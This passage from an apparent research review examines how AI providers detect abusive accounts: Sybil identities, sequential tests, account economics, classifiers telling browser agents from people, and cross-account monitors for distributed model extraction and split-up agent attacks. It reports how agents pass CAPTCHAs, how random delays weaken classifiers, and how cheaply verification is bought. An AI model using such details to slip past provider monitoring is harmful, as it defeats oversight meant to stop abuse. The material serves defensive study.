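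Identity records can help when behaviour can't, because the theorem covers only the evidence on which the groups match. A company that spreads its work over ten keys can show that it owns them all, while a relay with ten accounts in the names of ten unrelated people can't. If the detector uses both kinds of evidence, *p* becomes the share of weeks with an honest group that matches the relay in both its requests and its ownership records. If only one in a hundred of the honest groups in the earlier example also matches on ownership, *p* falls from 5% to 0.05%. The theorem then no longer sets a limit, though the provider still needs a good detector to find the difference.

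Multiple identities controlled by one party are often called Sybils. *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority, one party can always present itself as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. A cloud provider can act as that authority by demanding proof of identity or hiring a firm to check it, but this helps only to the extent that the proof is hard to fake or borrow. If a relay obtains genuine identity documents from unrelated people who each appear to be an ordinary customer, its identity records may look like those of honest customers.

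### Small differences and detection time

Where abusive and honest accounts differ only slightly, a provider can wait for evidence to accumulate. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that updates the evidence after each observation and stops once it is strong enough. Catching an abuser takes about ln(1/*a*)/*D* observations on average, where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is the chance that the test ever flags a given innocent account. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much an average observation reveals. It is the average, over an abusive account's observations, of the logarithm of each observation's probability for an abusive account divided by its probability for an honest one. *D* is zero if the two kinds of account behave identically.

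For example, suppose a warning sign appears in 20% of weeks for abusive accounts and 10% for honest ones. A week with the sign doubles the evidence of abuse (0.2/0.1), and a week without it multiplies the evidence by 0.89 (0.8/0.9). So *D* = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.89, or about 0.044. If the provider accepts a 1% chance of flagging an innocent account, the test stops when the evidence has grown a hundredfold. That takes (ln 100)/0.044 weeks on average, or about two years. If the sign appeared in 50% of weeks for abusive accounts, *D* would be about 0.51 and the test would take nine weeks.

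A 1% chance of error is too high for a provider with a million accounts, because the provider could flag up to 10,000 honest customers. Each tenfold cut in *a* adds 2.3/*D* to the time needed, which is another year in the first example and less than five weeks in the second.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, proved that no test can take less than ln(1/*a*)/*D* on average if it keeps its chance of a false alarm at or below *a* and always catches a real abuser eventually. They also showed that when there are several kinds of honest customer, the limit depends on the kind most similar to the abuser. In the first example, if a few start-ups show the warning sign in 18% of weeks, *D* falls to about 0.0013, and a test that protects them from false alarms needs about 67 years.

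The proof assumes that observations are independent and follow the same pattern throughout. Checking an account daily instead of weekly would make detection seven times faster if each day brought new evidence. But a start-up that innocently runs the same tests every night would show the same sign every night, and the detection method could soon flag this routine as abuse. The provider also has to learn what normal traffic looks like from past weeks, which may already include abuse. Khilar calculated that a practical version, with the length of history available in that study, would need about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign.

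The operator may not keep an account long enough for the evidence to build up. If they replace it with a new account under a new name, the provider has to start collecting evidence again. Identity checks that link the new account to the same owner would let the provider keep using the evidence it already has.

### What a fraudulent account has to earn

Detection time also determines how much an abuser can gain. Suppose an operator earns *v* per day from each account, keeps the account for *T* days before a ban, and pays *c* to open it and pass any checks. The profit per account is *vT* − *c*. At $2 a day, an account that costs $10 breaks even after five days. The operator loses $6 if the ban comes after two days and makes $50 if it comes after 30.

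Identity checks raise *c*, and fast bans reduce *T*. In this example, adding $20 to the cost of an account has the same effect on profit as banning it ten days earlier. Every new customer, honest or not, goes through the identity check, whereas a mistaken ban hurts only the customer who is banned. But the faster a provider bans accounts, the less evidence it has and the more mistakes it makes.

The operator loses money on average only if detection takes less than *c*/*v* days. By Wald's formula, the provider can detect accounts that quickly only by accepting an estimated error rate *a* of at least e^(−*Dc*/*v*). The table assumes that abusive accounts show a warning sign on 50% of days and honest ones on 10%, which makes *D* about 0.51 a day, and that the operator again gains $2 a day.

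| Cost of a verified account | Days to break even | Lowest error rate that makes the account unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2.5 | 28% |
| $10 | 5 | 8% |
| $20 | 10 | 0.6% |
| $40 | 20 | 0.004% |

These figures are hypothetical, but they show that identity checks and bans work better together. A provider that makes accounts expensive can wait for better evidence before banning anyone. If accounts are cheap, it has to ban a large share of innocent customers or let abusers profit.

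Economic research on Sybils, the multiple identities that one person controls, supports the idea that making identities more expensive can deter them. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* finds that an attack is profitable only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of identities, exceeds a threshold that varies by application. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to how many identities they have. If the others have three identities in total and each identity costs 0.1, a person earns 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. The second identity becomes unprofitable only if it costs more than 1.5. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies communities whose members pay each other in tokens, concludes that a modest cost per identity will often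 be enough. A provider of AI models may need a higher cost, because a second account with its own usage limit can be worth as much as the first.

Some checks cost very little to pass in practice. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) tracked sellers who pass phone verification for fake accounts. The average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. An operator who gains $2 a day would recover the American price in about three hours and the Japanese one in two and a half days. These prices are for phone checks on social media and shopping sites. Passing a check of passports or company ownership may cost much more.

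In the model, the operator pays *c* separately for each account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Identity Amortization*, using 2013 and 2014 prices for Google accounts that required a phone number. A single-use verification code cost $0.14, and a SIM card that could verify at least five accounts cost between $0.14 and $0.42. Assuming that every account needed its own number overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

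By the same calculation, some ways of raising costs hurt only honest customers. With SIM cards at $0.42, a one-cent rise in the price of codes would cost the attacker nothing, because the attacker would use SIM cards instead. A limit of three accounts per number would raise the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 without affecting a customer who needs only one. The limit would also burden customers with good reasons for several accounts, which Maleki and colleagues did not include in their model.

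*Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) argues that any one-off check becomes cheap if the account survives long enough, because an identity that costs *K* and lasts for *T* periods costs only *K*/*T* per period. A $10 account that lasts a year costs less than three cents a day. Bans counter this by making the operator pay for a new account.

Operators can also adapt to faster bans. He and Loh describe fraudsters as racing to take out as much as possible before the company stops them, so a shorter *T* may lead to a higher *v*. A provider can counter this by limiting how much a new account may use, though this slows down honest newcomers with large jobs. The model also assumes that the operator wants to profit from each account. A government-backed group may accept a loss on every account, and cost will stop it only if it runs out of usable identities. He and Loh expect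 identities that can pass checks to be scarce, and the price of such identities may rise with demand.

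## Experiments on telling people, scripts and AI agents apart in the browser

An operator whose accounts keep getting banned has to keep opening new ones, usually through a web page, where the provider can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The provider can also record this in its web console, where customers create API keys, rent servers and read bills. API traffic carries none of these signals. Several research groups have tested how well the signals separate people from software, including AI agents that use an ordinary browser. They report nearly perfect scores, but their tests were easier than a real sign-up page would be.

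### Why older checks assumed two kinds of visitor

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), websites moved from text to images, puzzles, audio and small games as machine learning became able to solve the simpler kinds. Some bot operators also paid people to solve the puzzles. Websites then added checks that require no action from the visitor. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, analyses cursor movements, cookies and browsing behaviour.

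Browser checks rely mainly on typing and mouse patterns. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), written for researchers who run online studies, lists the time between key presses, how long each key stays down and how often the visitor uses backspace. A very even typing rhythm suggests a program, and simple bots move the mouse in straight lines. In *Introducing Precursor*, which describes a Cloudflare product, Elmore and Wolters explain that people don't move the mouse this way because the wrist swings in an arc and the hand trembles slightly. They add that a person needs a moment to click a box after seeing it.

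These methods assumed that a visitor was either a person or a script following fixed steps. Scripts handle unexpected pages badly. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested three common browser-automation tools on protected websites. All three got past reCAPTCHA but failed when another CAPTCHA or Cloudflare's Turnstile presented a challenge. AI agents can look at the page and work out what to click. Two of the six agents tested, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence with at least one of the AI models tried, even when a site combined several defences. Agents with a "stealth" mode did no better with it switched on, and some became easier to detect.

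### Seven agents and 56 students

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to record visitors' behaviour, then sent seven agents to it: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They also recruited 56 undergraduates to do the same tasks on their own computers, which produced 546 human sessions.

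The researchers extracted 418 features of the browser and machine and 50 features of behaviour from each session. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. The classifier labelled each session as the work of a person or of one of seven agents.

The researchers measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when there are no mistakes. For the label "Manus", precision is the share of those labels that were correct, and recall is the share of Manus's sessions that received the label. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give 1.08/1.5, or 0.72.

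| Evidence | F1 on tasks seen in training | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The browser fingerprint did worst because it describes the machine rather than whoever is using it. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all had the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students had used their own computers. If a customer lets an agent work in their usual browser, the provider will probably see a fingerprint it already knows.

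Behaviour separated the agents much better. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent and Comet pasted whole answers into text fields, while Claude normally filled a field in one step without any keystrokes. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but with average gaps of only 1 to 10 milliseconds. The students left far longer and less regular gaps, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Counting corrections, one of the older signals, would have helped little, because Manus and Skyvern pressed backspace or delete about as often as the students did, though for other reasons. Skyvern, for instance, repeatedly typed an answer, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one.

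Mouse movement was one of the clearest signals. The agents' pointers appeared at their targets with no movement between clicks, whereas the students' pointers moved there continuously. Agents also scrolled in jumps, either straight to the target item or in a few short bursts. Most students scrolled for longer and less evenly, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further than the average student.

The behavioural classifier had partly learned the particular tasks it was trained on, as the right-hand column of the table shows. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell by as much as 0.37. A cloud company's sign-up page would also be a new task unless the company collected its own examples there. The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute with the browser fingerprint added, and some people fill in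 a sign-up form faster than that.

The experiment also can't show how many honest people such a classifier would flag. Its test set contained about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier got all of them right, its true false-positive rate could be almost 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of sessions). The real uncertainty is larger because each student supplied several sessions. At 3%, a provider would flag 30,000 of every million people who signed up. All the participants were undergraduates at one university, and older people or those who use assistive software may type and point quite differently.

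Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and repeated the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents finished their work. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Agents can identify themselves by signing their requests cryptographically, but this is voluntary and at least four of the seven did not do it.

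The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of these agents. Cloudflare's free controls are mainly for crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. Its paying customers can now use Precursor, which records behaviour throughout a visit instead of at one checkpoint. Elmore and Wolters argue, without giving error rates, that software can pass for a person briefly but has difficulty doing so for a whole session.

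### What a third label adds

Choudhary and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, trained four kinds of detector on people and bots only, with no label for agents. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of these sessions as human. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, did so for 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for 30.0%. The fourth detector, XGBoost, also uses decision trees and classified none as human. The researchers consider its success brittle because it relied on coincidences, such as the absence of scrolling.

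They then added a third label, "agent", and trained three kinds of detector on data that included agent sessions. These made no mistakes about agents in 30 runs that varied the random selection of data and the kind of detector. The researchers conclude that the two-label design caused the errors, but their remedy changed two things at once by adding both a label and examples of agents to learn from. They concede that a two-label detector trained to call agents bots would have caught them. That detector could not have distinguished agents from other bots, which matters to a provider that wants to allow its customers' assistants but stop scripts.

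The number of mouse-movement events per second and the variation in how long clicks last were enough to recognise the agents. The researchers had expected to rely on rhythm, because an agent pauses while its model decides what to do and then carries out several actions in a burst. They designed four features to measure this rhythm, but could remove all four without missing an agent.

Both features come from Playwright, the automation tool Claude used to operate the browser. Playwright issues clicks as commands, so they lack the small movements that a physical mouse produces, and their duration hardly varies. The detectors still recognised every session when the researchers made Playwright imitate human mouse movements or replay recordings of real ones. Choudhary and colleagues expect that agents that control a computer in other ways would probably escape detection, but they did not test any.

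The detector therefore recognises a type of automation tool, not an AI model. Ordinary scripts use the same tools, and many companies run such scripts to test their own websites. A real Playwright script might look just like an agent that uses Playwright. The study can't show whether this is true, because its bots were simulated. The researchers drew each bot's click length, typing speed and other features from probability distributions they chose. Their results on people and agents come from real recordings, but the boundary between scripts and agents depends on their assumptions about scripts.

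The human recordings also have a weakness, because they come from a public collection of people solving visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse, without typing or scrolling. The agents filled in forms, logged in, read pages and scrolled, so a detector could have learned that anyone who types is an agent. Choudhary and colleagues checked this by removing every feature tied to typing, scrolling and the agents' rhythm, and the detectors still found all the agents. This makes it less likely that the detectors relied on the difference in tasks, but does not rule it out, because moving a mouse to solve a puzzle differs from moving it to read an encyclopaedia. Wang and colleagues gave people and agents the same tasks and also found clear differences in mouse movement, which is better evidence that the differences do not just come from the tasks.

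The test is also smaller than it looks. Choudhary and colleagues report no missed agents in 22,990 predictions, but these come from ten passes over the same 2,299 sessions, some of which the detectors had trained on. Each separate test set contained about 154 agent sessions. With no misses among 154, the true detection rate could be as low as 97.6%.

### Recognising which agent it is

A provider might want to know which agent is visiting, for example to allow a well-known assistant and stop an unfamiliar one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared four layers of evidence: request timing, the set-up of the encrypted connection, headers (descriptive lines that a browser sends with each request) and behaviour on the page. Six agents each made 30 visits to a site with seven test pages. The researchers also recorded 30 people and 30 sessions from each of three ordinary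 crawlers.

The table gives the F1 scores for all visitors and for two groups. The behavioural scores exclude the crawlers, which did not run the page's recording script.

| Evidence | All visitors | Gemini's agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Connection set-up | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Headers | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

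Connection and header data could not identify Gemini's agent because its network traffic was almost identical to that of the Claude and ChatGPT agents. Behaviour distinguished the three, mainly through small differences in mouse movement and key presses. Behavioural data takes time to accumulate, so connection and header data were more useful during the first few requests. After three requests, the combined evidence gave an F1 score just above 0.6.

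The scores for people in the network layers may be high partly because the classifier learned to recognise their laptop. To protect participants' privacy, all 30 used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. When Kang and colleagues removed features that might identify the machine or its network, the score for people based on the connection set-up fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the combined score stayed at 1.00.

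That perfect score partly reflects the design of the website. The behavioural features included which pages each visitor had opened, and four of the agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. Only two agents clicked a button that appeared when the pointer passed over a panel. These habits help tell the agents apart on this site, but a sign-up form offers few such choices. The classifier was also tested only on visits with the same instructions and agent versions as its training data.

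Fayolle and colleagues found further reasons to be careful with network evidence. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on its maker's servers, used known data-centre addresses in 88% of its visits. Skyvern's cloud service did so in only 1%, because its traffic came from many addresses that looked like ordinary homes. Agents that ran on the researchers' own computers shared the researchers' connection and could produce the same connection fingerprints as a person using Chrome. The researchers could still tell all six agents from people by combining the layers, but their human visits came from just two of their own machines.

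Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026) tested whether a website could also identify the AI model behind an agent. They had 14 models control a browser through the same tool and recorded the clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. The F1 score for identifying the best-recognised model was 0.96 on one set of tasks. The average over all models and the four sets of tasks was about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

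This seems to contradict the Munich result because the two experiments compared different things. Choudhary and colleagues separated agents from people, and the traces left by the tool were enough for that. Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the tool constant, so only differences between models remained. Those differences also depend heavily on the tool. The classifier did little better than chance when trained on one tool and tested on another, and training it on both raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

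The classifier's average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.56 after fifty, so a short sign-up form would reveal little about the model. The classifier was also poor at detecting models that were missing from its training data. Its detection scores for most of these models were only somewhat above 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Such classifiers need regular retraining because agents change. Wang and colleagues froze the versions of Browser Use and Skyvern but could not freeze the commercial agents, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the study. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays between an agent's actions sharply reduced their classifier's accuracy, and that retraining on delayed sessions restored most of it. This kind of retraining requires recordings that the provider knows came from the changed agent. The provider can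 easily get them for a public product by running the agent itself, but not for private software that an abuser has modified.

Asking visitors directly often identifies AI agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents on online surveys that asked whether an AI model was helping. Claude's agent named itself correctly 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using a model once. Perplexity's agent made one such mistake. These agents had no instructions to hide, so the result is weak evidence about operators who want to avoid notice.

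### What browser signals say about intent

None of these experiments compared honest visitors with abusive ones. The agents made mock flight bookings, read articles and filled in test forms because researchers told them to, and the Munich bots differed in how well they imitated people, not in their purpose. The F1 scores therefore measure how well a classifier separates people from software or one agent from another, not how well it finds abuse.

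Suppose one customer asks Claude for Chrome to open a cloud account, and a reseller uses the same agent to open a hundred. Each visit would leave the same traces on the page, so a detector that uses only the traces of a single visit would flag the customer's visit as often as any of the reseller's. If the reseller instead pays people to fill in the forms, the detector will correctly identify the visitors as human and miss the abuse.

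A provider could refuse all automated sign-ups, which would add the cost of a person's time to each fake account. If a person needs five minutes per form and earns $3 an hour, that adds only $0.25, about the price of passing an American phone check. Honest customers who rely on an assistant, including some disabled people, would have to find another way to sign up.

A single label, "human" or "agent", may not fit a whole visit. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that Cloudflare's Precursor evaluated 206 million events in one day across about 73,000 sites, and that control often passed from a person to an agent and back within one visit. For example, a shopper might choose the goods and leave the payment to an assistant. Lee and Elmore conclude that website owners need to understand what a visitor is trying to do, so that they don't block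 customers they want.

Browser signals become more informative about abuse when the provider can link several visits. Three hundred sign-ups in one day by the same kind of agent could come from three hundred customers of a popular assistant. If the sign-ups also share a payment card, a single operator is much more likely to be behind them. Most of that evidence comes from the card, which would be just as suspicious if people had filled in the forms by hand.

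## Experiments on linking accounts by their requests

Even if an operator gives every account its own card, device and internet connection, the provider still knows what each account asked and when. Researchers have tested whether this information is enough to reveal a pool of accounts run by one operator. In several tests it was, but the same methods also flagged honest customers who work in a similar way, such as a company that tests a model or spreads its jobs over several keys.

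### Why one account reveals little

A distiller who wants answers to 1,640 maths problems a week might stand out by sending them all from one account, but fifty accounts would each have to send only about 33, or about five a day. Khilar simulated campaigns of this size in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

Earlier monitors such as PRADA (2019) examined one account at a time. In Khilar's tests, monitors of this kind caught at most 1% of the campaigns, partly because of low volume and partly because ordinary people can have very narrow interests. A student who asks only about chemistry homework may look more unusual than an account that sends 33 assorted maths problems. When Khilar ranked groups of accounts by how much their questions resembled a distillation data set, the top of the ranking consisted of honest accounts every week.

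### Grouping accounts by what they ask

Khilar's monitor runs once a week and uses only the text of each request and the account that sent it. First, a small language model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for requests on similar subjects.

The monitor then combines each account's embeddings into a profile. It subtracts what the same number of typical questions from the previous four weeks would produce, so popular subjects cancel out. It also divides by the square root of the number of questions, because random variation grows at that rate and busy accounts would otherwise look more unusual than quiet ones. An account with a typical mix of questions has a profile of random noise, while the profile of an account with many maths problems leans towards maths.

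Next, the monitor compares every account with every other. Two accounts that both lean towards maths are weak evidence of a link, but fifty accounts form 1,225 pairs, and most of those pairs would rarely lean the same way by chance. The monitor uses a standard technique from linear algebra to find the group with the strongest shared lean. In the first version, accounts with one extreme interest could dominate this step because the calculation compared each account with itself. Khilar's second version removed these self-comparisons and scaled all profiles to the same length, so that only their direction counted. A third version examined up to 20 groups a week instead of one.

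The monitor measures how concentrated the group's questions are on a broad subject and how many are near-copies of each other. The group's score is the logarithm of the first measure minus the logarithm of the second. If a group's questions are 60 times as concentrated as chance on the broad scale and twice as concentrated as chance on the fine scale, the score is ln 60 − ln 2, or about 3.4. A company that repeatedly fills in one template might reach 60 and 30, for a score of only about 0.7.

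Finally, the monitor calculates the same score for past weeks and sets its threshold at a level that only 1% of them exceeded. Khilar tried two shortcuts that failed. A threshold set once on early weeks caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks, because people's questions change over time. Shuffling the data to create artificial normal weeks removed the similarities between accounts that come from homework deadlines, shared scripts and other innocent causes, so the threshold came out too low.

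### Seventeen weeks of unseen data

Khilar had no access to a provider's logs, so he used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The collection replaces each internet address with a code, and Khilar treated each code as an account. This is a rough substitute, because everyone behind a university's shared address counts as one account and a person who changes connection counts as several.

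The campaigns had to be artificial because, as *Inference-Layer Security* points out, no public data set of AI use labels which sessions were abusive. Providers have reasons not to release one, since it would reveal how much abuse got through, expose them to legal claims and teach abusers which signs a detector uses. Companies also lack reliable labels internally. In the paper's simulation, the same detector output scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels but 0.313 against the late and incomplete labels that a real safety team would have.

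Khilar designed the monitor using about a million questions from 2023 and 2024, then fixed every setting and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks. In each test, fifty simulated accounts replaced fifty real ones and sent problems from a public set of maths questions. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm when the campaign was present and raised none for the identical group of accounts without it.

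| What the accounts were doing | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, no campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Distillation with maths problems, 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Testing a model on a maths benchmark, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Testing a model on a maths benchmark, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Random questions from real users, 50 accounts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

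The monitor caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, twice the rate Khilar had aimed for. Detection varied widely by subject during the design weeks, when the first version caught 93% of maths campaigns, 62% of programming campaigns and only 1% of campaigns that used a broad mix of general instructions.

An alarm also flags only some of a campaign's accounts. In the design weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the first version flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of its accounts. A provider that banned them would remove 6 to 15 of the campaign's 50 accounts and leave the rest working.

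### The benchmark runner

The two middle rows of the table show the most serious problem for a provider. Khilar simulated an innocent group that used three or ten accounts to test a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that developers use to measure reasoning. In the design weeks, the group triggered the first version in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillers did. In the 17 later weeks, the figure was 87% to 88%.

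The two groups look alike because both work through a long list of maths problems, and the provider can't see what happens to the answers. Khilar concluded that the monitor detects a group of accounts that concentrate on a subject ordinary users rarely raise, whatever their reason. Khilar had expected it to recognise something specific to distillation, namely machine-written questions with the duplicates removed. But the monitor caught campaigns that used human-written problems more often (94%) than those that used generated ones (79%), and sending four rephrased versions of each problem reduced detection only from 88% to 80%.

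Innocent tests that cover many subjects caused far fewer false alarms. A group that ran MMLU, a benchmark with questions from law to biology, triggered the monitor in 2% to 7% of weeks. So a customer's risk of a false alarm depends on which test it runs.

The false-alarm rate of about 2% is probably too low for API customers, because it comes from people chatting with ChatGPT, few of whom run benchmarks. API customers routinely run them to compare suppliers or to check that a new model still works for them. If a group of customers running benchmarks appeared in one week out of ten and triggered the monitor 87% of the time, it alone would add almost nine percentage points to the false-alarm rate. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging these customers would also let distillers go undetected, because no test can separate groups whose requests follow the same pattern.

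### What a distiller learns before the alarm

A distiller keeps the answers it collected before a ban, so Khilar also measured how much a weekly alarm would reduce a distiller's gains. Khilar trained a small model, which initially solved 3.5% of the GSM8K problems, on question-and-answer pairs like those a campaign would collect. Its score rose by 8.8 percentage points with one week's worth of pairs and by 12.7 points with three weeks' worth.

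The monitor typically raised its first alarm in the first week. But checking every week at a 1% threshold creates many chances for a false alarm, and a quarter of the 16-week test runs without a campaign had at least one. A test that accumulates evidence from week to week limits this risk but needs about three weeks.

Three weeks, or even one, may be too long. A different small model gained 9.8 points from only 100 answers and no more from 900, probably because it already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format. Neither result is strong evidence about a large laboratory that wants to copy a leading model's reasoning, since Khilar trained only small models and used existing answers instead of collecting them from a live model.

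### Campaigns in a large population

In Khilar's main tests, the campaign made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under observation. At a provider with 100,000 customers, a campaign of 50 accounts would make up 0.05%, and one of 2,000 accounts would make up 2%. When Khilar reduced the campaign's share to 2.5% or below, no version of the monitor caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

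Khilar traced the failure by pooling accounts from different weeks into larger populations. The first version of the monitor caught every campaign in a population of 250 accounts and none in a population of 10,000. When Khilar gave it the right fifty accounts, their score was above the threshold at every population size, so the evidence was still in the data. But larger populations contained groups of honest accounts with stronger shared interests, and the monitor picked those instead.

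The third version was meant to solve this by scoring several groups. It found 93% to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with a threshold that Khilar set using the test data, which a provider could not do. With a threshold set from past data, its false-alarm rate was 5% at best. Khilar estimates that at 100,000 accounts it would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week.

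A provider that already knows some of a campaign's accounts, for example from payment records, can find the rest much more easily. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the fifty accounts whose profiles were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The result somewhat overstates how well a real provider would do, because the provider would not know that fifty was the right number to add.

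### Monitoring traffic without naming accounts

A provider can also compare all recent requests with past ones before looking at individual accounts. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, grouped requests into windows of 1,500 and measured how much the mix of subjects in each window differed from that of ordinary traffic. They set the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary requests with each other, so the detector needed no examples of attacks.

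The detector flagged 0.3% of windows without an attack. It caught every window in which attackers sent at least 25% of the requests, 93.7% of windows in which they sent 10%, and 59% of windows in which they sent 5%. The detector needed large windows. In a separate test in which attackers sent 5% of the requests, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

Liu and colleagues also tested older monitors on the same kinds of text. PRADA, which its designers had tested on requests to image classifiers, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49% of attackers, so it did no better than chance.

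An alarm from the newer detector applies to a whole window of 1,500 requests. If attackers sent 5% of them, the provider knows that about 75 are suspicious but not which ones or who sent them. The detector also relies on a history of past requests that contains no attacks. When attackers had sent 5% of those past requests, it flagged 62.7% of innocent windows. A provider that has missed earlier abuse could have this problem.

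Khilar re-tested Liu and colleagues' detector on real weeks from WildChat, where it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks against a target of 1%. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary windows from the same collections as their reference data, so nothing changed between the two. Some of those collections contained only film reviews or news articles, which are far more uniform than what customers send to a general AI model. When Khilar adjusted both detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate, the first version of Khilar's own monitor caught 80% of maths campaigns and Liu and colleagues' detector caught 58%.

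Monitoring across accounts may work better when the requests contain hints of harm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied attackers who divide a break-in among several accounts so that each conversation looks like ordinary engineering work. Their monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains several moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the newest one. About 99% of requests skip this review and have almost no delay.

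In simulated traffic, this monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than one that read each conversation separately. Its advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew, as in Khilar's experiments. Its first step can pick up signals that a distillation monitor lacks, because a request to test a stolen password, unlike a maths problem, is a little suspicious in itself. But that suspicion doesn't show whether a customer is acting lawfully. Brown and colleagues used hacking exercises as their examples of misuse, so their test would have counted a security student doing the same exercises as an attacker. They noted that they were not arguing that providers should refuse such exercises.

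### How shared software shows in the timing

Even when questions look ordinary, the software sending them can follow a regular pattern. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar used only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished.

Suppose an operator has forty API keys and eight workers, which are copies of a program that run side by side. Each worker sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends the next one. Code called a dispatcher chooses the key for each request. The provider sees forty customers, but no more than eight requests are ever in progress at once, whichever keys the dispatcher chooses. The number also stays close to eight, because a worker that finishes on one key soon starts on another. If the forty customers were unrelated, the number of them busy at once would vary more, sometimes being two and sometimes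 twenty.

Khilar measures this with a ratio, *R*, which is the variance of the total number of requests in progress divided by the sum of the variances for the individual keys. For unrelated customers the variances add up, so *R* is 1. If every worker is busy a share *p* of the time and picks among *M* keys at random, *R* is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/*M*). With forty keys and workers that are busy 80% of the time, *R* is 0.2/0.98, so the variance of the total is about a fifth of what it would be for unrelated customers.

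Other dispatchers leave more specific traces. If workers take keys in order from a shared list, neighboring keys are busy at overlapping times, and the busy stretch moves down the list and then starts again at the top. The provider can reconstruct the order without seeing the list by checking which keys overlap. If an answer on one key repeatedly ends just before a request starts on another, the same worker is probably using both.

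The number of workers in a pool can also be estimated from the logs. If a pool sends two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds to receive an answer and pause, the pool has eight workers. In two of Khilar's runs, this estimate was within about 0.4 of the true number for every pool whose workers were always busy.

### From a few accounts to the rest

These patterns are most useful when the provider already knows some of a pool's accounts, perhaps from their questions. The question-based monitor identified at most 31% of a campaign's accounts, and timing could help find the others.

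Khilar's method gives three scores to each active key that isn't already known to be the operator's. The first is high if the key tends to be busy when the known keys are idle, the second if its requests tend to start just after answers on the known keys end, and the third if it is busy at the same moments as the known keys. To decide which score to trust, the method hides each known key in turn and checks which score ranks the hidden key highest. The method needs no other examples of the operator's software.

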